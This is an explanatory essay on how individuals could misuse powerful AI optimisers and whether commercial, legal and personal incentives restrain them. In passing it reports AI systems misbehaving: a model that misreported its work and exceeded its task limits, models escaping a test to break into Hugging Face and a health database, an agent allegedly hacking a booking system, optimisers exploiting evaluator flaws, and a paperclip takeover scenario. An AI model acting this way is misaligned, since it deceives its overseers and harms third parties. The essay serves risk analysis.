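# Misuse risk when individuals can use powerful AI optimisers

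## What is a powerful optimiser, and what does it mean for an individual to have one?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means harm done because a person gives an AI system a harmful goal and the system helps. Companies, governments and private individuals can all misuse AI. One reassuring argument is that firms will avoid the most dangerous kind of system because it is bad for business. This argument may not apply to individuals, who may have quite different motives and little to lose. Whether it does depends partly on what such a system is and what it takes for an individual to use one.

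An optimiser is a system that searches a set of possible actions or designs for those that score highest on a given objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a stricter definition, in which the search must run inside the system and the system must contain an explicit representation of the objective. Their definition depends on how a system works, whatever its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Planning software is one, because it searches possible plans for those that do well on a stated measure.

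### The search and the objective come apart

Suppose a driver has to get a three-metre-high van across town and asks a route planner for the quickest way. The options are three roads. The objective is driving time in minutes, and lower is better. The planner searches by working out the time for each road and returning the road with the shortest time. The table gives the planner's answer under that objective and two others.

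| Route | Lowest bridge | Minutes | Minutes, plus 1,000 if the van does not fit | Minutes with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | none | 34 | 34 | −34 |
| High Street | 4.2 m | 29 | 29 | −29 |
| Canal Road | 2.7 m | 22 | 1,022 | −22 |
| **Answer** | | Canal Road | High Street | Ring road |

Under the first objective, the planner sends the van into a bridge. The software works correctly, but the driver left the van's height, which mattered, out of the objective. A weaker planner with only the two main roads on its map would have returned the High Street, and the driver would never have noticed the omission. This hazard is general to strong search, because the more options a system can reach, the more of them score well for reasons the user would reject.

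The last column would suit a driving instructor who wants a learner to drive for as long as possible. The code that lists the roads, adds up the minutes and compares the totals is the same for all three columns. The optimiser's skill lies in this search, and whoever sets the objective decides what it is used for.

According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, researchers at a drug-discovery company reported in 2022 that they had reversed the toxicity penalty in their own molecule generator. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules, which nobody made or tested. One of the researchers, Fabio Urbina, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

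Some newer systems leave the objective to the user by design. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built to improve computer programs, uses a language model to generate variations on a program and an evaluator to score them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the evaluator. AlphaEvolve cannot alter the evaluator, but it can exploit its flaws. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes candidate programs that earned a high score by returning an unexpected type of output, which the scoring function mishandled.

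### How a language model comes to act as an optimiser

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a great deal of text, to continue whatever text it receives. As *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out, this raw model is not an optimiser, and developers have to train it to act as one. They use reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that rewards outputs which score well.

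Users can also achieve the same end by putting the model in a loop. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) described how a program can pursue a goal on its own by calling a language model for one mental task after another. The goal is a sentence or two of ordinary language in a file that anyone can read.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former AI lead at Tesla and a co-founder of OpenAI, released a 630-line script that shows how little code and hardware an optimiser can need. The script gives an agent, meaning a model and the tools it can operate, the training code for a small language model and about five minutes on a single graphics processor for each experiment. The agent changes the code, runs the training and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise undoes it. VentureBeat reported that one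 overnight run completed 126 experiments. Another run tried about 700 changes in two days and found roughly 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to reach a standard level of performance from 2.02 hours to 1.80, on code that Karpathy had thought was already well tuned.

Eric Siu, who founded an advertising agency, applied the loop to marketing almost at once. His agent rewrites a web page or a cold email, sends it out, and keeps whichever version draws more positive replies. According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the pattern extends to any task with a fast measure of success that a script can compute. This limit matters for misuse because someone who wants to cause an effect in the physical world often has no such measure, or can get one only by trying the thing and waiting for the result.

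An optimiser's objective can include written values as well as a number. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model worked on a programming task in repeated sessions, with no memory between them. In each session, the agent read the log of earlier attempts, picked the one change that would most advance a set of written values, tested it against a scorer and saved the result. Agents given different values built different things, even though the model, task and loop were the same. So a user can redirect this kind of search by rewriting a few paragraphs of plain English.

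It may be unclear whether the language model in such a loop is itself an optimiser under the strict definition from Hubinger and colleagues. This matters little for misuse, because the model, the scorer and the script together search for whatever scores well on a measure that a person chose.

AI safety writers worked through this logic before such loops were common. In one thought experiment, a user asks a text-predicting model how to get a lot of paperclips, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for something more creative, the model writes a short program that prompts a language model for strategies and carries them out. The model has no desire for paperclips and no hidden plan; it writes the program because that is a good answer to the question. Once the user runs it, the program pursues the goal by making copies of itself, coordinating them and improving itself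 within minutes, and the story ends in catastrophe. The moral is that the danger comes from the strength of the search, and that a strong search will produce agents because they are an effective way to achieve a goal.

A related idea is that of "capable optimisers", systems that actively work towards a goal and are far better than people at planning, prediction and persuasion. On this view, there is reason to worry even if most AI systems are not capable optimisers, because the few that work to increase their own abilities are likely to end up with the most influence.

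Much of the paperclip story is now ordinary practice. Agents write and run code overnight with nobody watching. VentureBeat also described 35 networked agents that ran 333 experiments in one night and shared their discoveries. The story's runaway ending remains conjecture. In Karpathy's loop and in the experiment with written values, the agents improved a small model or a piece of software, but the model running them did not change. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) find it credible that a capable optimiser would go on to seek power over people, but grant that establishing this would take extensive empirical evidence. Misuse does not depend on the runaway ending, because a person with a harmful objective needs only a search that works and tools to act on what it finds.

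How well it works over a long task is a fair question. Hägele and colleagues split a model's errors into bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance, the tendency to go wrong in a different way each time:

error = bias² + variance

The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when all the error is consistent, to 1, when it is all scatter. They ran models from 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, coding problems and tests of safety-related behaviour. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its failures looked like scatter.

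A hostile user would find such a tool less dependable on long jobs, but this may give little protection. The same experiments showed that combining several attempts reduces the random variation, and a loop that keeps only improvements discards most random failures. Random failures protect people mainly when a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker, such as attracting attention.

### Misuse, careless use and misalignment

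Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort AI risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, it is the user. Their example is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that human misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

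In careless use, a person who intends no harm causes it by giving a capable system a goal without adequate limits. For example, the owner of a struggling newsletter might tell an AI marketing agent to increase the number of positive replies, without limiting whom it may write to or what it may promise. Overnight, the agent might send thousands of strangers a false offer.

Misalignment means that a system pursues aims that neither its maker nor its user intended. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting far more keys than it could use, although nobody had given it that goal.

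Authors draw the boundaries differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts it as misalignment when a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose, which would include the newsletter. Keeping carelessness separate is useful when the user is an individual, because a person working alone doesn't have the colleague or lawyer who, in a company, might spot a missing limit before the system is started. Yum adds people who give reckless instructions while drunk, and well-meaning people who build a system for a cause without realising who is behind it.

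Alignment research aims to make AI systems try to do what their designers or users want. If it succeeds and a system follows its user faithfully, the key-hoarding kind of failure disappears, but the hacker now has a tool that does what hackers ask. Yum's argument centres on this problem. It starts from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal to build agents with plain-language goals because such agents are easier to align. Yum reasons that if they are easier to align with human intentions in general, they are also easier to align with harmful ones, so more people will build harmful systems. Some people may try merely because they believe it has become easy. Readable plans could also embolden them. A group that would hesitate to use an AI on a weapons project, for fear of an accident, might go ahead if it could check the system's reasoning line by line.

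Yum goes further, arguing that such agents would probably do more harm than good overall. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that the comparison should count only the difference alignment makes to each outcome. Better surveillance and better cancer detection would arrive with or without progress on alignment, so neither should count. Kirk-Giannini adds that Yum's list of bad outcomes omits the main one alignment is supposed to prevent, a catastrophe in which people lose control of an advanced system. Yum had argued that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, for example by botching a translation. Kirk-Giannini answers that the worry has always been about competent systems with the wrong aim, not simple systems that produce nonsense.

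The reply defeats the claim about the overall balance, at least as Yum argued it, but not the narrower claim, and Kirk-Giannini accepts that there may be hard trade-offs between the two risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the trade-off more exact by asking whom a system is aligned to. Any member of that group can turn the system against everyone outside it, whose interests have no weight in its objective. If the group is a single user, that means everyone else. The purely conceptual argument that alignment invites misuse fails if the group includes every being whose interests matter morally, because then no one is outside it.

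Present-day systems fall between those cases. Developers train them to help the user but refuse requests that would hurt others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that a small amount of further training can overwrite the tendencies this training instils, including the refusals. They also distinguish a system whose goals match its user's today from one whose goals keep matching as the user's change. The second is far more useful for a long plan with many steps, whether the plan is good or bad.

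### Who has access, and how

Individuals, small groups, firms and states might all set an AI system a harmful objective. States and large firms can already hire their own experts, but Grey and Segerie expect AI to let one motivated person do what used to take a team of specialists and a lot of money. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. The same system probably gives more uplift to a person with no team than to a government that already has several teams of specialists.

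An individual can use a powerful optimiser without owning one, if they can set the objective and run the search. They can gain this ability in four main ways.

The most common form of access is a subscription. The model runs on the provider's servers, and the user types requests into the provider's application, where the provider can watch for abuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that anybody can still attempt a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. A programming interface lets the user's own software call the model, so the user can write the loop and the scorer. Some interfaces also allow fine-tuning, where the user trains the model further on examples they choose.

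The third route is to download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. The holder can remove its refusals and change its internal workings directly, without going through a provider. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard open release as the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. The strongest abilities become available on private hardware only after a delay.

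The last route is theft. Shah and colleagues want developers to limit how many people can access a model's weights without someone else's approval, because the restrictions on the provider's servers don't apply to a stolen copy. Few private individuals could steal the weights alone, but they might not have to. A thief can publish the weights, and anyone who downloads them is then in much the same position as the model's designers.

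## Do commercial incentives keep firms away from dangerous optimisers?

The argument that commercial incentives keep firms away from dangerous optimisers rests on five premises. Customers avoid products that harm them. Reputations are valuable and slow to rebuild. Courts award damages to people injured by products. Regulators watch the industry and can penalise carelessness. Firms earn nothing from destruction, because they need customers who are alive and able to pay. If all of this holds, a firm that could sell a dangerous optimiser will either make it safe first or not sell it, whatever its managers think about ethics.

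Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain how these pressures work in good conditions. Suppose a company knows how safe its product is, and buyers can tell too, either before they buy or from what goes wrong afterwards. Buyers who value safety will refuse a risky product or pay less for it. An unsafe release will also damage the company's reputation and may bring lawsuits or burdensome rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and officials for years therefore profits from taking care. Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI at the time, treat firms as interested only in profit. They regard this as a worst case, since the other motives of people at AI companies mostly favour care as well.

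Lawsuits can cost firms a lot of money. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, a data breach cost the credit bureau Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, $575–700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. Most of the people whose data leaked had never chosen to do business with Equifax, so the law can sometimes protect people outside a firm as well as its customers.

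Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argues that safety is part of what customers buy. According to the blogger alont's *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, Ball compares alignment to a car's powertrain rather than its airbags. In his view, a model that does what its user wants is a better product, so companies will pay to improve it. Ball now has an interest in the answer because he is moving to OpenAI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

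The economist Robin Hanson has defended a broader version of the argument. Large companies can already do things that no single person can, and competition and law restrain most of them. Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AI systems, and he expects the same two forces to push each supplier to make its systems obey the law and serve customers well. This argument holds only if there are enough suppliers for customers to leave a bad one and harms are small enough for a court to remedy.

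### Two models that firms held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected technology and security firms, to help them find and fix software flaws. According to Just Security, this ability mattered because hackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of discovered flaws, and experts need a lot of time to turn a flaw into a working attack. Mythos could do this by itself, potentially within minutes or hours.

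Profit could explain why Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* notes that sceptics will call Anthropic's claims a publicity stunt, and Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts saw limited releases of this kind as marketing. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell could increase demand for it. But Anthropic was turning away paying customers while OpenAI, according to Fortune, was preparing a model that might match Mythos. That looks more like acting on principle, or out of fear of how courts and legislators would respond to a wave of attacks.

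The restriction was also temporary. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Just Security had warned that holding Mythos back would help only temporarily, because companies such as OpenAI and Google were likely to develop similar abilities. So the episode is evidence that a firm will delay a dangerous product and add safeguards, but not that commercial incentives will stop it from selling one.

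OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to explain by profit. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Tests had shown that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the limits of its task without asking.

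"For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its authority, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Customers want both, and few businesses would pay for an assistant that lies about its work.

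Fear of regulation may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow its development of AI, which it announced in August. Two of its models had escaped from a test that summer and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Another had got into an Australian health database, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. TechSpot pointed out that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It gives security as its reason for the pause, but a firm would probably have done this whether it was acting on principle or worried about Congress.

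GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence about misuse. Its faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers, and commercial pressure is strongest when customers are the ones harmed. Fixing those faults would not prevent misuse, since an obedient model would also obey criminals. Mythos is better evidence because the people most at risk from it had no dealings with Anthropic.

### Harm to people who are not customers

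An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so those who make the transaction ignore it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault. Drivers could have refused to buy a car with bad brakes, but pedestrians weren't buying the car, so they had no influence on how much Volkswagen spent on brakes. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, applies the same reasoning to AI. Users who get hurt can complain, demand compensation or switch to a competitor, but outsiders aren't customers and can't withhold their business.

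Misuse further weakens the commercial incentive for safety, because the harm is what the customer wants. A fraudster comparing two models will choose the one that refuses less, so the less careful firm gets the sale. Private contracts do not help either, because bystanders never agreed to them. A reader of Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, objected to Ball's preference for contracts over lawsuits on the grounds that contracts settle only what a company owes its own customers.

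Customers would struggle to enforce safety even if they cared about it. Askell and colleagues compare an AI model to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor plan when the first failure might be irreversible. The company may not know whether its model is safe either, since its engineers cannot fully explain what a neural network does or test every possible input. Alont makes a related point in reply to Ball's powertrain argument. A company can show buyers that its model refuses to help make a bioweapon, and buyers will reward that. But nobody can yet show them whether a model shares their values or merely behaves well while people are watching, so the market gives companies little reason to get the model's values right.

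Regulators could make up for some of this if they had the staff and the power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can move fairly easily to another country if they dislike the rules in their own.

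### Races and small risks

Anthropic runs separate programs, called classifiers, alongside its models to detect and block output that could help someone make a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models for users. Honest customers get nothing extra for this money, because the classifiers protect other people. Some other companies also use classifiers, but when Amodei wrote in January 2026, nothing required any company to keep them. A company that dropped them could charge less than its competitors or keep the savings. Amodei calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, although all of them would do better if nobody did.

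Askell and colleagues describe how a race between firms leads them to cut spending on safety. One company spends less so that it can move faster. This improves its chance of coming first and lowers everyone else's, so the others cut back too. They may end up in the same order as before, but with riskier products. The race can continue until winning is barely worth it.

Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they do not compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers together set a minimum safety standard that every drug company has to meet. The minimum for AI was much lower when they wrote, and Amodei's point about classifiers suggests that it still had gaps in 2026.

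Some evidence suggests that AI firms do watch each other in this way. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI warned that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that both companies began in response to the dangers of corporate AI and then gave way to the same market incentives. Both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Schneier and Sanders probably overstate how completely the companies changed, since only two months before filing, Anthropic held back Mythos. Still, a company with outside shareholders must answer to more people when it gives up revenue.

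Races are not inevitable. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this often outweighs the benefit of being first. Firms can also cooperate if they trust each other and would all suffer from a disaster. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Amodei both called for slower development and stronger safety measures, as Rai reported. These calls could be sincere, but a profit-seeking firm would also make them if it wanted to slow down and expected to lose business by doing so alone.

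Firms may risk even a global catastrophe, although their managers and shareholders would die in it along with everyone else. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone who must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet built. They believe that models will become a threat to humanity at some size, but they put the chance that this model is dangerous at only 1%. Cancelling the project would badly damage their career. If it would end their career, cancelling is worth it to them only if they value humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as that career. Many decent people might not value it that highly, or might not act as if they did.

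AI Impacts gives a smaller-scale example, in which a customer can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The customer believes that relying on such systems is slowly taking control away from people, and cares about this, but a single purchase makes almost no difference, so they choose the AI and save $9,900. They have even less reason to choose the human if they expect everyone else to use AI lawyers. These examples concern systems with bad aims of their own, but the same reasoning applies to a manager who releases a model that one user in ten million might turn into a weapon.

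### The most a firm can lose

Even if courts always held the responsible party liable, they could not take more than that party owns. Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, so the threat of being sued does little to deter them. A large company can also be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

Let *H* be the size of a possible harm and *A* the assets of whoever might cause it. After a disaster, a court can take *H* or *A*, whichever is smaller, which mathematicians write as min(*H*, *A*). Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of disaster from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The expected cost to the actor is then:

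without the precaution: *p*₀ × min(*H*, *A*)

with the precaution: *c* + *p*₁ × min(*H*, *A*)

The precaution is worth buying only if the second figure is lower than the first, which means:

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*H*, *A*)

For society as a whole, the full harm counts, so the precaution is worth buying whenever *c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H*. The two tests agree as long as the actor can pay for everything. Once *H* exceeds *A*, the actor ignores the excess. (The formula assumes that the actor cares only about money and that *c* is small compared with *A*.)

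In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) quotes Ball's figures for a hypothetical case of misuse. A malicious user carries out a cyberattack with an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The table shows how much it is worth paying to make such an attack one percentage point less likely, with a private individual added for comparison.

| Who decides | Most they can lose | Value of a one-point reduction in risk |
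|---|---|---|
| Society | $5 trillion | $50 billion |
| Firm worth $800 billion | $800 billion | $8 billion |
| Person with $50,000 | $50,000 | $500 |

Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid catastrophes when doing so has real costs today. Baker replies that the incentive is considerable but too small, and the table supports this. A firm that would pay $8 billion to cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point will take many precautions, but it will reject those that cost between $8 billion and $50 billion per point, even though the public would want them.

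Baker also shows that a weaker incentive need not reduce spending on precautions in proportion, because the first precautions usually reduce risk the most. In this example the chance of the $5 trillion disaster starts at 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm to society is $500 million. Baker assumes that the firm can lose only $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish before a court could seize it, so the firm's own expected loss is $40 million. The figures imply that every $20 million spent on precautions cuts the risk tenfold. The firm would then do best to spend $13.3 million, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. However, the owners would lose the goodwill too, and if the full $800 billion is at stake, the firm's best amount rises to about $19 million. On the same curve, a person with $50,000 would spend nothing, because each dollar spent on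 precautions would reduce their expected loss by far less than a cent.

A firm's incentive to prevent harm therefore depends heavily on the size of the harm. Lawfare cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. An $800 billion company could pay for the hurricane damage, so it has a strong financial incentive to prevent harm on that scale, provided that courts would hold it responsible. It could pay only a twentieth of the cost of the pandemic.

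The size of the firm matters just as much. Suppose a provider spends $1 billion a year on inference and could save $50 million of that by dropping its classifiers. If misuse could cause $5 trillion of harm, society should want the classifiers as long as they cut the yearly chance of that harm by at least 1 in 100,000. A firm worth $800 billion would want them only if they cut it by at least 1 in 16,000, and a firm worth $8 billion only if they cut it by at least 1 in 160. So the commercial argument is weakest for small AI companies, which have less to lose and may be more desperate to catch up.

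Real firms may have an even weaker incentive than the table shows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several reasons. A firm may expect the government to rescue it. Founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident. Part of the reputational damage from a disaster would also fall on other AI companies, much as one nuclear accident can discredit every reactor, so no firm takes all of it into account.

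### Proposed repairs

Most proposals are meant to make firms bear more of the cost of the harm they cause. One is strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage it causes however careful it has been. Under negligence, the usual alternative, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil argues that courts judge reasonable care too narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used standard safety methods, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Under strict liability, the company has to consider that question itself, because it must pay for the damage even if it used those methods.

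How much liability would reduce misuse depends on how legislators write the law. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make a developer liable when an AI system wrongs someone in a way that neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended or could have foreseen. In Weil's example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business and does not realise that the agent is stealing people's identities. If the user had intended the theft, the bill would not apply. The injured party could sue the user, who may have only $50,000, or try to prove that the developer was negligent.

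Others think strict liability goes too far. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence because it better accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. A model's maker earns nothing from researchers who benefit without paying, so making it pay for all the harm could discourage a product that does more good than damage. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI to the telephone network. Nobody can sue the phone company over a fraudster's calls, and Ball thinks technologies with so many uses need statutes and regulation instead. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a phone line, can help plan the fraud.

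It can also be hard to decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get them into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. A court might divide the blame among the company that made the model, the one that built the agent, the cloud provider and the user. According to Axios, dividing the blame is even harder when a business builds its agent on an open-source model.

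Liability cannot take more from a firm than it has. A Noema article points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a system which killed a million people would bankrupt its maker long before the victims were properly compensated. Weil proposes making firms pay for the catastrophes they risk as well as the smaller harms they cause. In an example from LawAI, an AI system injures 100 people in a clinical trial, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so each person receives an extra $20 million. This would work while the firm is still solvent, but it requires a court that can tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.02% one. It also requires a smaller accident to happen first, and with misuse the first successful attack may be the large one.

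Compulsory insurance would deal with the limit more directly. Suppose a law made every leading developer buy $1 trillion of cover. If the insurer could see how careful a firm was and set the price accordingly, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would save the firm $10 billion in premiums, whatever the firm was worth. If the insurer could not tell, the firm would save nothing by being careful and would no longer fear a lawsuit, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers have sometimes overcome it by inspecting their clients and paying for safety research. Trout finds that they have also underpriced cover to win business and encouraged clients to satisfy checklists rather than reduce risk.

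Trout therefore wants the law to require insurance only for catastrophic risks, provided by a single specialised insurer that the AI companies would ideally own together. A firm could not satisfy the law by setting up its own insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although that company did not fund the research.

Private insurers may still refuse the largest risks, and they have few past losses to base prices on. In an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed that the government insure developers and charge each one a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk in a survey designed to reward honest answers, so the scheme depends heavily on whether that design works. Another proposal, published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make the leading AI firms jointly responsible for whatever one of them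 could not pay, which would give each firm a reason to watch the others. But a careful company could have to pay for a careless competitor's disaster, and even the combined wealth of the industry might not cover a pandemic.

Under Ball's own proposal, government would license private bodies to set safety standards and inspect developers. A developer that chose to take part and passed would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse. This would give it a strong reason to meet the standard, which might include monitoring for dangerous requests and testing against jailbreaks. It would have less reason to go beyond the standard, because it would no longer be liable for what its users did.

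A lot would therefore depend on the inspectors. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, objects that the companies would pay their own inspectors, and compares this to the credit-rating agencies. Banks paid those agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave high ratings to investments that collapsed in 2008. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would give some force to the other duties in the framework it examined.

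A law can require safety audits of AI developers without protecting them from liability. According to X-Risk Daily (2026), an automated news digest, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May 2026 that it no longer supported one bill's liability protection and that it backed another bill requiring outside safety audits. Later that month the digest reported that the state's governor would sign a law requiring independent audits every year for AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers, which have the least to lose, would be exempt.

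## Why do the same incentives restrain individuals less?

A firm has customers to keep, a reputation to protect, assets a court can seize, staff whose cooperation it needs, and officials who know where to find it. A private person working alone has some of these in a weaker form and lacks the rest. But people also have a conscience, a fear of prison and relatives who worry about them, and these restrain them considerably.

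### What remains of each restraint

The profit motive restrains some individuals much as it restrains firms. A fraudster needs victims with something to steal, and an extortionist needs someone left to pay. But a person who wants revenge, or who hopes to advance a cause through violence, gets what they want from the harm itself and has no revenue to lose by causing more of it.

Reputation restrains only someone who has to keep the same name, and an individual can open an account under a false name and abandon it afterwards. Most people care what their neighbours think, but this deters them only if they expect the neighbours to find out, and an attacker who wants to be famous would welcome the publicity.

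The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a person with $50,000, who could not pay the damages for any large harm. Criminal law partly makes up for this by threatening imprisonment, because a poor person has as much liberty to lose as a rich one. This is a serious restraint on ordinary crimes, but it also has a limit. Someone who already faces life in prison for one killing has little more to lose by killing a thousand people, so the deterrent stops growing as the harm becomes catastrophic.

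A firm also needs its employees to agree. Engineers have to build the product, lawyers have to approve it, and any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. A person who delegates the work to an AI system doesn't need anyone's agreement. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured this difference on a small scale in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They asked 390 people to write instructions for reporting the results of die rolls, where higher numbers earned more money. Another 975 people and several language models then carried out the instructions. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though complying earned them more. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly complied. Strongly worded bans on cheating in this particular task reduced the models' compliance most, but every new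 task would need its own ban.

Those models are now old, and developers have since worked more on refusals. The human result will probably hold up longer. Half of the people who received a dishonest order, with a few cents at stake, refused to carry it out.

The same research tested the honesty of the people giving the orders. In one experiment, 597 participants took part in ten die rolls each, earning from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents on average, and one who reported a six every time would earn 60. The table shows how many participants were honest under each method of reporting.

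| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave a machine an exact rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train a machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people have to admit to themselves. Someone who writes a rule that turns every two into a six knows that they are ordering a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine. People who use optimisers can avoid the admission in the same way, because they also set only the goal.

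The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, since anyone who set the dial even one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as most people now do with AI, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating, and they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. So conscience seems to restrain people fairly well when they must put what they want into words, and it should restrain them more when they are asking for help with killing someone.

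The last restraint on firms is their visibility. A regulator can list the companies that train the most capable models and send inspectors to them, but it can't inspect everyone with a subscription. Individuals are visible mainly to people who know them. According to the Department of Justice's *Lone Offender*, the FBI reviewed 52 terrorist attacks that lone offenders carried out in the United States between 1972 and 2015. Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'* reports that bystanders had worried about the offender's behaviour in every case. However, someone else learned of the research, planning or preparation in only 25% of cases.

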